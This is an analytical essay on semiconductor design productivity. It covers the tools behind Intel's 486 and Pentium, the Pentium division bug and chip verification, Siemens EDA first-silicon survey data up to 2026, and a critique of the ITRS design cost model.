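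Gene Hill, who directed microprocessor development, considered running a conservative backup project in parallel. He asked Gary Gannot, whom Intel had stationed at Berkeley for two years, whether students' code was reliable enough. Gannot said it was, and Hill went ahead, moving 15 open engineering positions from his own budget to the company's tools department. Any estimate of the labour saved on the 486 should subtract the labour spent building the tools, though later chips also benefited from that work.

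The 486 design team grew to somewhat over 100 people. Gelsinger, who managed it, remembers a core of about 120 and a project of four years. If the team averaged 60 people, the design took 240 person-years, nearly five times the 50 planned for the 386. Transistors per person-year would then have fallen slightly, from 5,500 to 5,000. The calculation is shaky because the 386 figure comes from a plan and the two totals may cover different jobs, but it provides no evidence that the new tools reduced the amount of work.

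Transistor counts only loosely indicate how much design work a chip took. With the usual six transistors per bit, the 486's 8-kilobyte cache would account for about 393,000 transistors, a third of the chip's total, most of them in copies of one small circuit. Gelsinger told the Computer History Museum that he added a few transistors to the design so that the total would end in 486.

### The two-year rhythm

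Albert Yu, the manager who wanted a new microprocessor every two years, argued for new tools when he visited Berkeley during the 386 project, because he thought Intel could not keep that pace without them. The main processors arrived further apart than that. A table by Gelsinger and colleagues gives intervals of three, four and four years from the 4004 to the 286, and the same intervals from the 286 to the Pentium.

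Intel produced as many major processor generations in the 11 years when it introduced automatic layout and synthesis as in the 11 years before. Transistor counts grew 58-fold in the earlier period and 23-fold in the later one. Yu may have used a looser definition of a new processor, since new process generations came about every two years and Intel changed its architecture at roughly every second one. The design projects did not get shorter either. Gelsinger gives about four years each for the 386 and 486, and an interviewer for Stay Forever's *Intel Pentium* puts the start of the Pentium project around 1989, four years before the chip appeared.

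Gelsinger and colleagues describe "stunning acceleration" in the 486 program, but they do not say how long the project would have taken without the new tools. They make a good case that it would have taken longer or needed many more people. The dates are consistent with the tools letting Intel build larger chips at a steady pace, though manufacturing may have set that pace.

### Designing the 486 on the 386

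Late in the 486 project, Intel moved its design work from mainframes to Unix workstations. The engineers were eager to develop the 486 on machines with 386 chips, and then the Pentium on machines with 486 chips. This is the most literal example of computers designing their successors, although nobody recorded how much of the work ran on Intel's own processors.

Part of the benefit came from having many computers. An Intel system called NetBatch pooled engineering workstations around the world, so a team could use machines at sites where it was night. Simulation, which took most of the computing time, suited this arrangement because engineers could divide it into independent jobs. Each change in a TimberWolf run starts from the result of the one before, so the run is harder to split up and benefited much less from cheap microprocessors.

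Workstations also responded faster as engineers typed, which mattered because so much of their work had moved to a screen. Gelsinger recalls the designers noticing that they spent nearly all their time on software and rarely went to the laboratory.

### What the engineers credited

*Such a CAD!*, a 2010 history by Gelsinger and colleagues, credits larger computing resources with a very significant gain in productivity, but dates that gain from the 1990s. By then Intel had already introduced automatic layout and synthesis.

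For the 1980s, they emphasize other changes. RTL, which they call a higher level of abstraction, let engineers describe what a circuit did without drawing its gates. Standard cells made the layout more regular, and splitting problems into parts, such as checking logic and timing separately, also helped. They single out the combination of CMOS, a hardware description language and synthesis, and argue that none of the three could have transformed productivity alone.

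Several of these changes worked by limiting engineers' choices. Intel had tried to use a gate-level simulator on the 8086 in the 1970s but failed because the designers used clever transistor arrangements that did not correspond to standard gates. A faster computer would not have solved that problem. CMOS, which Intel adopted largely to reduce power consumption, brought designers closer to a standard set of gates. Even then, project groups resisted a common cell library because each wanted its own cells.

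Berkeley's researchers gave their programs away, Intel paid for some of the research, and people moved between the two. Berkeley's contribution therefore did not come from faster computers either, at least not directly. The authors may overstate Berkeley's role, since they had worked closely with its researchers for years, and they warn that their memories may contain errors. But TimberWolf and MIS existed before the 486, and Intel built its system around them.

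There is a good argument that computers deserve more credit than this, because they may have done more to make layout with standard cells usable than to speed up work that engineers were already doing. According to Shirriff, Bell Labs was researching the method in the early 1970s, but it became popular only in the mid-1980s, when faster computers and better software made it practical. TimberWolf's largest test took three and a half days on a VAX. A machine ten times slower would have needed five weeks, too long for a team that expected to correct the circuit and run the program again.

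In the Pentium's design, synthesis handled the control logic, so the slowest part was now the datapath, where people still turned circuit diagrams into layout. The layout staff already had a suitable editing program, but their productivity tripled only after the few weeks of training and extra automation described in the first section. This gain applied only to datapath layout. If that work had made up a fifth of the project's labour, the total would have fallen by about 13%.

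## Verification from the Pentium division bug to the 2026 industry survey

From the 386 onward, simulation took up most of the computing time on Intel's processor projects. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the work of verifying a whole chip grew faster than the chip's size.

What a circuit does next depends on its inputs and on what its memory elements hold. With *n* storage bits, it can be in up to 2^n states. A small controller with 10 storage bits and 4 input wires has 1,024 states and 16 possible inputs in each, which makes 16,384 cases to check. The table shows what happens when the controller doubles in size, then doubles again:

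| Storage bits | Input wires | Cases | Time at a million cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 16,384 | 0.016 seconds |
| 20 | 8 | 268 million | 4.5 minutes |
| 40 | 16 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years |

Each added storage bit doubles the number of possible states in a circuit, a problem engineers call state explosion. Faster computers barely help, because a machine ten times as fast can check every state of a circuit with only about three more bits in the same time. Simulation can therefore only sample the states of a real chip.

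The number of possible states exaggerates the difficulty of verification. A circuit can never reach many of them, and many others differ only in unimportant details, such as the number a register holds. Engineers aim their tests at the cases that seem to matter, which works as long as they choose the right ones.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's 486 worked out one bit of a quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, which produces two bits per step. It resembles long division in base 4, except that each digit of the answer can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because a negative digit can correct an earlier one that was too large, the hardware doesn't need to find each digit exactly. It looks up a suitable digit *q* in a table, using only the first few bits of the remainder *P* and the divisor *D*, and then computes the next remainder:

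P_next = 4 × (P − q × D)

The method works as long as the size of *P* never exceeds 8/3 of *D*. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, worked through what went wrong close to that limit. Suppose *D* is 1.125 and *P* is 3. The right digit is 2, which leaves 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 3 again. Very close to this point, the Pentium's table wrongly contained 0, so the hardware subtracted nothing and multiplied 3 by 4 to get 12. The register for *P* could hold only numbers between −8 and 8, so it stored 12 as −4. That value was also outside the range the table covered, so the hardware again subtracted nothing. Multiplying by 4 gave −16, which the register stored as 0. With the entire remainder lost, the rest of the answer was wrong.

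Tim Coe, who designed arithmetic hardware at another company, found one of the worst cases, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The Pentium's answer was off by about one part in 16,000. Multiplying that answer by the divisor and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 leaves 256 instead of 0.

Intel said that a faulty script had left five entries out of the table. Thirty years later, Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table's contents from the transistors of a faulty chip and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Shirriff blames a mathematical mistake in defining the table. Pratt had already wondered whether someone had applied a rule for adjusting the table's boundaries to the wrong one. *The Pentium Problem* reports another claim, that someone had wrongly proved that the hardware would never use those entries. The chip is better evidence than Intel's statement,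 but it cannot show how the mistake happened.

Either way, the design software would not have flagged the errors in the lookup table. Intel used Berkeley's Espresso program to pack the table's 2,048 entries into 112 rows of a programmable logic array, which reproduced the errors along with the rest of the table. The corrected version needed only 74 rows.

About one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers went wrong at double precision, the usual format for scientific work. Intel's Sharangpani and Barton (1994), in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. At one error per 9 billion divisions, their estimate implies about 900 divisions a day, which a Pentium could finish in half a millisecond. Pratt showed that real calculations can trigger the error much more often than random ones. A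 program that started with the number 1 and kept combining its results at random produced a division error every few minutes. Among divisions of small whole numbers, each reduced by a millionth, about one in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

Intel's own tests revealed the bug in May 1994, about a year after the Pentium went on sale, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in a study of prime numbers and told others. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. The recall cost Intel $475 million.

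The bug came to light only after manufacture, when divisions could be run far faster than in simulation. A Pentium could do 9 billion divisions in 75 minutes. At 34 cycles per division, the same work would have taken almost ten years on a simulator running at 1,000 cycles per second, the top speed of IBM's Engineering Verification Engine on a complete system. Simulating the divider alone would have been faster, but someone would have had to think a test of that size worth running. Tests aimed at particular table entries would probably have missed the bug too because, as Pratt pointed out, nobody writes a test for an entry that they believe the hardware can't reach.

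### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification means trying to prove that a design behaves correctly in every case. For the divider, the proof only needs to cover a single step. If the magnitude of *P* is at most 8/3 of *D* at the start of the step, the table must always supply a digit that leaves a remainder with a magnitude of at most 2/3 of *D*. Multiplying that remainder by 4 gives the next step a *P* that is again within the 8/3 limit. If this holds for every table entry the hardware can use, it holds for all 34 steps and every pair of numbers. In the example above, the limit after subtraction is 0.75, but a digit of 0 leaves 3, so the proof fails at the faulty table entry.

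Pratt thought computers should check such proofs, because hand-checked proofs are unreliable and make people feel they no longer need better ones.

This is an example of property checking, in which engineers state a rule that the design must always obey and software looks for a way to break it. Suppose that four parts of a chip take turns using a shared wire. Four storage bits control the turns, and a single 1 moves around them:

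```
0001 → 0010 → 0100 → 1000 → 0001
```

In this four-bit ring, two bits must never be 1 at the same time. A checking program starts from 0001 and follows every possible next state until it finds no new ones. It finishes after four of the 16 states, and a 32-bit version needs only 32 of about 4.3 billion. If a mistake in the circuit allowed 0011, the program would report the steps that led there. The number of states becomes a problem again when a chip contains many such circuits. Eight independent 32-bit rings have about 1.1 trillion combinations of reachable states. Formal tools can often describe huge sets of states with a short formula instead of listing them, but this does not always work.

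Equivalence checking, which proves that two versions of a design do the same thing, avoids most of the state explosion. If both versions have the same memory elements, the software can compare the logic feeding each element separately, so a chip twice as large needs roughly twice as many comparisons. IBM used this approach on the 3081, and Intel later used it on the Pentium. But equivalence checking can't detect a mistake that both versions share. If the RTL already contained the wrong division table, a circuit that copied the table would have passed.

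After the recall, Intel worked with university researchers on proving that floating-point circuits and their microcode were correct, which led to a new research group, the Strategic CAD Labs. Equivalence checking became a routine part of Intel's design process. Property checking helped mainly in simulations, where software flagged violations of the stated rules. Gelsinger and colleagues concluded that formal verification had not fully delivered on its promise. When they wrote their history, simulation was still Intel's main verification method and used more than 80% of its design computing.

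At that share, making every other design program instantaneous would have saved less than a fifth of the computing. The share also means that most of the extra power from each new generation of computers went into testing more cases. That could catch more bugs or make a larger chip manageable, but it would shorten a project only if engineers were waiting for simulations to finish.

### Hardware emulation

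Emulation makes the sampling much faster by using existing hardware to imitate the unbuilt chip. Software divides the new chip's netlist among many reconfigurable chips or special-purpose processors, which together behave like the finished design. An emulator evaluates huge numbers of gates in parallel, whereas a simulator on an ordinary computer works through them a few at a time. Itoh and Kadomoto's FPGA runs used the same idea on a single small processor.

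An emulator running at a million cycles per second would complete the 9 billion Pentium divisions in three and a half days. It also lets programmers start an operating system on a chip that does not exist yet, though one second of work on a 3 GHz processor would take 50 minutes. However, engineers spend longer preparing the design and usually see less of what is happening inside it. Manufacturers build emulators from existing chips, so this is one way that better hardware directly helps engineers check the next generation.

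A chip that passes every test at this stage can still fail. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when everything interacts under real conditions, even though their blocks are correct, their formal properties hold and their software starts in emulation.

### Twenty years of surveys

Siemens EDA, the chip-design software business of Siemens, has surveyed the industry with the Wilson Research Group since 2007, usually every two years. For most of that time, about 30% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, according to Siemens' *Part 12* of its report on the 2022 survey. The rate then fell:

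| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% | 69% |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The older figures come from Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020), and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens EDA takes the long stable period as a sign that verification was improving about as fast as designs were becoming more complex. That fits the view that better tools let engineers keep up, but the same reasoning implies that they stopped keeping up around 2022.

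The share of project time spent on verification has hardly changed. It averaged 57% in 2014, 54% in 2016, 53% in 2018 and 56% in 2020, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* puts it at roughly half. The share can stay steady even if checking grows faster than design, because it measures how much time companies gave to verification, which depends on launch dates, and is a poor measure of how much the chip needed. Companies can also add verification engineers without lengthening the project. In 2020 the average chip project had 11.4 verification engineers at its peak and 10.3 design engineers, who spent about half their time on verification. If those numbers are typical of the whole project, about three quarters of the engineering labour went into checking.

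Much of that labour consists of working out why tests failed, which engineers still have to do even if a faster simulator gives them the results sooner. Verification engineers on chip projects spent 41% of their time debugging in 2020 and 24% creating tests and running simulations. A later edition of the survey put debugging at 47%, according to the industry site SemiWiki.

Debugging is also among the leading uses of AI in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* lists the other main uses as generating tests and measuring how thoroughly they exercise the design. In 2026, the first year the survey covered the subject, 82.8% of respondents reported using AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across their verification work. The most commonly reported benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging, and the main obstacles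 were connecting AI to existing tools, poor or unavailable data, and lack of trust.

The first percentage is less impressive than it looks because Siemens defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimization methods, and 284 of the 604 respondents worked on FPGA designs. The published findings show that engineers widely use AI in this broad sense and think it helps, but they give no estimate of the hours saved.

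### How much the numbers can bear

In 2026, 320 respondents worked on chips, and 16 of them (5%) reported first-silicon success. In a random sample that size, chance could move the result by two or three points either way. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* gives 597 participants for 2024. Even if only 150 of them had answered this question, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points between the two years, and the actual gap is more than nine. The drop is therefore probably too large to be sampling noise, provided the two surveys reached similar people.

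That condition is harder to check. From 2007 to 2022, Siemens found respondents through industry lists, including the members of its own training site. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, it switched in 2024 to a company that supplies qualified participants, so exact comparisons across that change are unreliable. The fall from 24% to 14.4% may therefore partly reflect a different group of people. The fall from 32% to 24% came before the change, and the latest fall came after it. However, according to the original 2024 report, its sample came from several industry lists. If that description is right, the change happened between 2024 and 2026, which would weaken the comparison that Siemens considers its clearest.

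The mix of projects may also have contributed to the drop. Siemens reports particularly strong participation in 2026 from people designing processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. If these projects are more likely to need a second version, a larger share of them would lower the overall first-time success rate without any project doing worse. But even if they never succeeded the first time, the share of all other projects would have had to fall by about two thirds to explain the whole drop.

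The survey's sponsor, Siemens, sells verification tools and benefits from alarming numbers. Wilson conducted the survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers. One Siemens executive called the 2024 result "astonishing and shocking" while presenting a new set of tools that he said improved productivity fivefold. In July 2026, less than two months before publishing the latest results, Siemens (2026) announced AI agents that check their own work in chip design. However, Siemens says that it left its account team's customer list out of the 2024 sample, and Harry Foster is cautious about attributing the results to any cause, including a lack of automation, the explanation that would suit a tool vendor best. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want another survey, ideally from someone with nothing to sell, but it is not evidence that this one is wrong.

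### Harder chips and planned failures

A low success rate could mean that chips have become harder to design. Siemens favours a version of this explanation, arguing that chips now combine more processors, software, safety features and security features that can interfere with one another.

Size alone does not explain it, since smaller designs were less likely to work the first time in both 2014 and 2016. One possible reason is that they had smaller teams. In 2020, projects with fewer than a million gates had about five design engineers and five verification engineers at their peak, while those above 80 million had about 16 and 18. Small chips also often contain analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages and which the digital methods described here mostly don't cover. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs below a million gates needed another version because of analog problems.

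Experience may matter more than size. In 2025 Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* argued that the decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had recently started designing their own chips. It gave no separate success rates for them and ended by recommending a Siemens product. Still, the 2016 survey found that projects using more advanced verification methods were more likely to succeed, which is at least consistent with the argument.

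Some companies may also deliberately accept a failed first version. A manufactured chip is by far the fastest way to test a design, so a team in a hurry might send the design to the factory early and correct the errors it finds. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four additional versions. Matt Graham of Cadence, another competitor, described customers who had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. If such increases are common, the first-time success rate could fall while the industry finishes more chips.

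The schedules offer a partial check on whether companies expected the extra versions, because a planned second version should already be in the timetable. If companies had expected most of them, the share of late projects should not have risen much, but it rose from 66% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. The possible change in recruitment makes this comparison less reliable too, but the rise suggests that many of the failures were unexpected.

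## The industry roadmap's estimate of designer productivity, 1990 to 2011

The Siemens surveys record how projects turned out but do not measure designer productivity. The ITRS, the industry's joint forecast, provides an estimate of it and set out the industry's research needs for the next 15 years. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who worked on the 2001 edition, counted 839 experts among its contributors. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, co-chaired the chip design working group. Kahng reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group had more than 50 members from companies and universities by 2013.

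The group wanted to put a money value on better design methods, so it built a cost model. The model first appeared in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), and its main formula is short:

labour cost = cost of an engineer-year × gates in the chip ÷ gates per designer-year

The model accounts for design software in the same way as labor, using the yearly cost of one engineer's tools instead of pay. It starts in 1990 with $181,568 for an engineer's salary and overheads and $99,301 for tools. Pay normally rises by 5% a year and tool prices by 3.9%, though both rose more slowly for several years after 2001.

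### Where the $7,708 million comes from

The 2011 edition of the ITRS estimates that designer productivity rose from 4,000 gates per designer-year in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2011, a 300-fold gain, or 31.2% a year. It applies this gain to a hypothetical processor with 48.9 million gates, meant for a portable consumer device. It estimates that designing the hardware costs $25.7 million and would have cost $7,708 million without the design innovations of 1993 to 2009.

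Both figures are easy to rebuild. At 1.2 million gates per designer-year, the chip takes about 41 designer-years, so each one costs roughly $630,000 including tools. At the 1990 rate, the same chip takes far longer:

```
48,900,000 gates ÷ 4,000 = 12,225 designer-years
12,225 × $630,000        = $7.7 billion
```

The larger figure is therefore the smaller one multiplied by 300. It combines the chip and wages of 2011 with the productivity of 1990, and adds no evidence beyond the productivity estimate. It also includes the cost of a year's design software, at 2011 prices, for each extra designer. At the model's growth rates, tools account for roughly a quarter to a third of the $7.7 billion, which is odd because the figure assumes that the software never improved.

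Nobody would have built that chip with the methods of 1990. A company that expected it to earn $100 million before design costs would make about $74 million after them with the methods of 2011, but would cancel the project if it had only those of 1990. The innovations are therefore worth about $74 million to this company, or about 1% of the saving that the model implies.

A more realistic alternative is a smaller chip. At the 1990 rate, 41 designer-years produce about 163,000 gates, a third of 1% of the reference chip. The benefit of the innovations was the difference in usefulness between those two chips, and the model does not assign a monetary value to that difference. The ITRS partly acknowledges this by warning that, without further innovation, either costs would become prohibitive or chips would have "less valuable content".

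The same model appears in ITRS's *2003 Edition Design* (2003), ITRS's *2007 Edition Design* (2007) and ITRS's *2009 Edition Design* (2009). The reference chip starts as the processor of a handheld organizer and grows with each edition. Dividing its gates by the productivity estimate gives the labour:

| Edition | Gates in reference chip | Designer-years | Hardware design cost | Cost without the innovations |
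|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 million | 33 | $15.1 million | $342 million |
| 2003 | 4.9 million | 39 | $20.1 million | $630 million |
| 2007 | 17 million | 28 | $15.5 million | about $900 million |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | 26 | $15.7 million | about $1,800 million |
| 2011 | 48.9 million | 41 | $25.7 million | $7,708 million |

In the model, productivity rose about 13-fold between 2001 and 2011, but the chip grew about 16-fold, so the labour needed to design it increased by a quarter. The supposed saving rose from $327 million to almost $7.7 billion over the same period, although the chip became no cheaper to design.

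The planners expected this to continue. The 2003 edition lists the productivity a ten-person team would need in future years, and the figure rises 59-fold between 2003 and 2018. Over the same period, the time to design a new chip falls from 12 months to nine.

### Splitting the 300-fold gain

The 2011 edition attributes the growth to nine changes, each with a year and a percentage. They fall into four groups:

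| Source of the gain | Changes and their factors | Combined factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing blocks | small blocks, 1997 (4.4); large blocks, 1999 (1.39); very large blocks, 2007 (3) | 18.3 | 51% |
| Better tools | place and route, 1993 (1.39); integrated synthesis and layout, 2001 (1.64); verification suite, 2003 (1.38); modelling above RTL, 2005 (1.6) | 5.0 | 28% |
| Identical parallel cores | 2009 (2) | 2.0 | 12% |
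| Broader engineering roles | "tall-thin engineer", 1995 (1.64) | 1.6 | 9% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, and on a logarithmic scale a doubling counts equally whenever it happens. Counting added gates instead would give more weight to later changes. The parallel cores of 2009 raised productivity from 600,000 gates to 1.2 million, which is half of the increase since 1990, but only because the other changes had already multiplied the starting figure by 150. The same doubling in 1990 would have added 4,000 gates. With logarithms, the share for reuse is ln 18.3 ÷ ln 300, or 2.91 ÷ 5.70, which is 51%.

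The share of the gain credited to tools depends on how the table's entries are classified. According to the table's description, the 1993 entry records automatic place and route moving from the chip manufacturer to the design team. The software may have existed already, in which case the gain came from changing who used it. The 2005 entry describes a new way of working above the register-transfer level, where engineers model hardware and software together before dividing the work between them. This relies on software and on the decision to describe chips differently. Excluding these two entries from the tools category lowers the tools' factor from 5 to 2.25 and their share from 28% to 14%.

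The boundaries of reuse are just as uncertain. According to the table, parallel cores allow "high reuse", since engineers design one core and copy it. Counting these cores as reuse raises reuse's share of the growth to 63%. But reuse also depends on software. A block stored as RTL can go into a chip made with a different process because synthesis software can translate it into new gates, and engineers need verification software to check that the blocks work together. Crediting software with all the gains from reuse as well as its own would raise its share to 79%.

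Faster computers are not among the nine changes in the table. They surely helped the tools, but the table does not separate their contribution from that of better algorithms. The fivefold gain from tools alone amounts to about 8% a year over 21 years, compared with 31.2% for everything together. If reuse and parallel cores would have arrived on much the same schedule with slower computers, the design loop could have contributed at most 8% a year. That assumption is doubtful, because verifying a chip with tens of millions of gates takes so much computing.

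### What a reused gate is worth

Counting reused gates can greatly raise the productivity figure. For example, a team might spend one designer-year designing 200,000 new gates, the model's figure for 2005, and a second fitting in a finished block of 2.2 million gates from another company. Its productivity would be 2.4 million gates over two designer-years, or 1.2 million per designer-year, which is the 2011 figure, even though the engineers still design new logic at the 2005 rate.

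Buying the block saves the team 11 designer-years, but across the industry that saving is offset by the work the supplier did to make it. The ITRS breakdown of development costs includes design software, test chips and depreciation but not purchased blocks, so the calculation seems to omit the suppliers' labour.

Reusable blocks also cost more to make, because their designers have to document them and allow for conditions that a single project could ignore. ITRS's *2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001), a companion chapter about the kinds of chips driving the industry, puts the cost at two to five times that of a block for one use. It also includes a Japanese working group's estimate that a designer completes 360,000 gates of new logic or 720,000 gates of reused logic in a year. By that estimate, reusing a block still takes half as much work as designing it again, because engineers have to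 learn how it works, connect it and verify the result.

These figures can be used to calculate when reuse saves labour. If making a block reusable doubles the labour of designing it, and each later use takes half the labour of a new design, three uses take 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 units, the same as three separate designs. The block then saves labour from the fourth chip on. If making it reusable takes five times the labour, it breaks even on the ninth chip. Reuse therefore suits processor cores and other blocks that many companies need, but it helps little with a circuit that makes one product different from its competitors.

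The Japanese figures are also inconsistent with the 300-fold gain. They imply that a chip made entirely from reused logic takes half the work of an entirely new one, so reuse can at most double productivity. In the roadmap's table, reusing small and large blocks had already raised productivity sixfold by 1999, and reusing very large blocks later tripled it. Replacing the table's 18-fold gain from reuse with a doubling would reduce the total from 300 to about 33. Bigger blocks may well save more work than the blocks of 1999 did, so 33 is probably too low, but the total still depends heavily on the disputed gain from reuse.

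Parallel cores raise a similar question, because copying a core takes little design work but doubles the gate count, whether or not anyone can use the second core. The roadmap acknowledges that gates are a poor measure of usefulness. Its footnote cites a "Law of Observed Functionality", which states that the number of transistors grows exponentially while the value of the system grows only linearly.

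### Who made the estimates

The productivity figures come from Gartner/Dataquest, a market research firm that the design group asked to measure productivity in 1990 and estimate the effect of each later change. The appendices that present the figures do not include the number of companies or projects the firm examined, though the 2001 edition refers readers to a supplement. Market researchers were still involved when Smith (2014) revised the model in *Updates of the ITRS design cost and power models*. Smith worked at Gary Smith EDA, an analyst firm that covered the design software industry.

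The percentages look more precise than they are. The gain is 38.9% in both 1993 and 1999, and 63.6% in both 1995 and 2001, and measured values would be unlikely to repeat like this. The repeats make sense when the figures are converted into designers per million gates, which gives 250, 180, 110, 25, 18, 11, 8 and 5 for 1990 to 2005. Going from 250 to 180 designers raises productivity by 38.9%, and so does going from 25 to 18. The underlying estimates were evidently round numbers. If the firm had chosen 12 designers for 2001 instead of 11, that year's gain would have been 50%.

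Much of the later growth also started as a forecast. The 2001 edition predicted a 37.5% gain in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench", software that would divide a design into blocks and run suitable verification tools on each. The 2007 edition moved the intelligent testbench to 2011 and attributed the same 37.5% gain in 2003 to a more ordinary set of verification tools. The 2011 edition postponed the intelligent testbench again, to 2012.

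Three other predictions had a similar history. The 2001 edition forecast a 60% gain for 2005, the 2003 edition a tripling for 2007, and the 2007 edition a doubling for 2009. All three appear in the 2011 table at their predicted size, one under a new name. Combined with the 37.5% gain, they multiply productivity by 13.2, which is nearly half of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. The predictions may have been good, but the later appendices describe no new measurement that confirmed them. The 23-fold rise from 1990 to 2001 is better supported.

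The editions also contain smaller inconsistencies. Those of 2003, 2007 and 2009 all report average productivity growth of 39.6% a year since 1990, although they cover periods of 13, 17 and 19 years and their own tables give about 30%, 34% and 35%. The 2009 edition estimates that costs would be 115 times as high without the innovations, but its table puts productivity at 300 times the 1990 level. Excluding the 2009 doubling, as the edition's wording suggests, still gives a factor of 150. The text of the 2011 edition mentions seven major innovations, but all nine in its table are needed to reach a factor of 300.

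The estimates disagree most about the level of productivity. Gartner/Dataquest put it at 56,000 gates per designer-year in 1999. The Japanese figures for that year are about six times as high for new logic and 12 times as high for reused logic. According to a footnote in the 2003 edition, the two groups may have looked at different markets, with different amounts of custom circuitry and different methods. That is plausible because an engineer who tunes a fast processor by hand completes fewer gates than one who synthesizes the control logic of a camera. An industry average therefore depends heavily on which projects it includes.

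The figures vary even within one edition. The 2003 edition's list of requirements gives 1.9 million transistors per designer-year for a ten-person team in 2003. At the roadmap's usual four transistors per gate, this is 475,000 gates, nearly four times the 125,000 in the same edition's cost model.

The ITRS argues that the Japanese estimate would make the benefit of innovation even larger. That is true only if the 1990 starting point stays at 4,000 gates, in which case productivity would have risen 90-fold by 1999 instead of 14-fold. But the Japanese estimate is for 1999 alone, and if that group's kind of project was already six times as productive in 1990, the growth rate would be the same.

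### The design productivity gap

The ITRS used its estimates to argue about what the industry called the design productivity gap. The number of transistors a factory could put on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them. The idea goes back at least to the National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997), which showed design productivity growing by about 20% a year and described the widening gap as the consensus of experts from industry, government and universities.

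Four years later, Kahng's *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* called the gap famous and reported that available transistors grew by 58% a year and the ability to design them by 21%. At those rates, available transistors would grow 97-fold in ten years and design capability 6.7-fold. The labour needed to use every transistor would therefore grow about 14-fold, doubling every 2.6 years, almost the same pace as Moore reported in 1979.

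The 21% rate is hard to reconcile with the cost model that Kahng's working group published in the same year, which shows productivity growing by 32.8% a year from 1990 to 2001. Both rates are below 58%, but over those 11 years the lower one gives an eightfold gain and the higher one a 23-fold gain. Reuse may explain some of the difference. Without the gains from reusing small and large blocks, growth in the cost model falls to about 13% a year, so a measure that counted only part of those gains could be near 21%.

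A company whose engineers can't design enough logic to fill a chip has to fill the space with something else, make a smaller chip or hire more engineers. Memory is the easiest filler because software can generate large blocks of it from one small circuit. The *System Drivers* chapter models this choice by fixing the effort at ten designer-years and the chip's area at one square centimetre, then calculating how much of that area can be logic. In 2001 the designers can choose almost any mix of logic and memory. If productivity then grows by only 42% per process generation, a chip in 2016 has to be about 95% memory.

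This is a better answer than $7.7 billion to the question of what would happen without improvements in design. It holds the budget steady, as a company might, and the result is a less interesting chip. Kahng mentions a similar Japanese forecast that memory would take up 94% of the chip by 2014 if productivity kept growing at its rate at the time and design effort stayed the same.

For designers to keep the freedom they had in 2001, their productivity had to double with each process generation. The estimated growth of 31.2% a year raises productivity 2.3-fold in three years but only 1.7-fold in two, so it was enough for the three-year generations that the 2001 edition assumed but too slow for two-year ones. The growth required per generation fell after 2007, when the density of actual products began to grow 1.6-fold per generation instead of doubling, according to ITRS (2013).

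### Praise and alarm

Every edition discussed here combines its account of huge savings with a warning, first printed in 2001, that the cost of design is "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". The two are compatible because, even after a 300-fold gain in productivity, costs in the model rise quickly whenever chips keep growing and productivity does not. At 1.2 million gates per designer-year, a chip twice the size of the 2011 reference chip would take 82 designer-years.

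But both messages also supported the same request for money. The 2001 edition complained that investment in manufacturing technology far exceeded investment in design technology. In the 2013 paper, Kahng lists the cost model as an example of the group's "advocacy" for design software and academic research, at a time when the software industry's revenues and research funding had stagnated. The group could cite large past savings as evidence that earlier money was well spent, and the looming threat as evidence that more was needed. Kahng deserves credit for being open about the advocacy, but it is a reason to treat the $7,708 million as an argument for funding rather than a measurement, especially since the group chose a comparison that makes the number as large as possible.

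The warning did not come true for the reference chip's hardware, which cost between $15 million and $26 million in all five editions. The cost of software written for the chip grew to exceed that of the hardware, reaching $24.0 million in 2007 and $29.6 million in 2009. A measure based on gates does not include this software. In the 2011 edition, the software cost drops to $14.1 million, apparently mainly because a new entry in the table assumes that programmers became four times as productive that year by testing their code on a simulated chip before the real one existed.

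## Design teams and budgets since 1971

The roadmap's reference chip never existed, so nobody can compare its 41 designer-years with a real payroll. Real teams are hard to count too. Companies rarely publish headcounts, and the published ones leave out different people:

| Processor | Transistors | Design effort | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 (1971) | 2,300 | 4 people | the engineers usually credited with it, without the layout draftsmen |
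| 386 (1985) | 275,000 | 50 person-years | the plan, before the project fell behind |
| 486 (1989) | 1.2 million | about 120 people | the core team as its manager remembers it, without the programmers who built the tools |
| Typical leading-edge chip (2026) | billions | hundreds of people | a general estimate by Krishna and colleagues |

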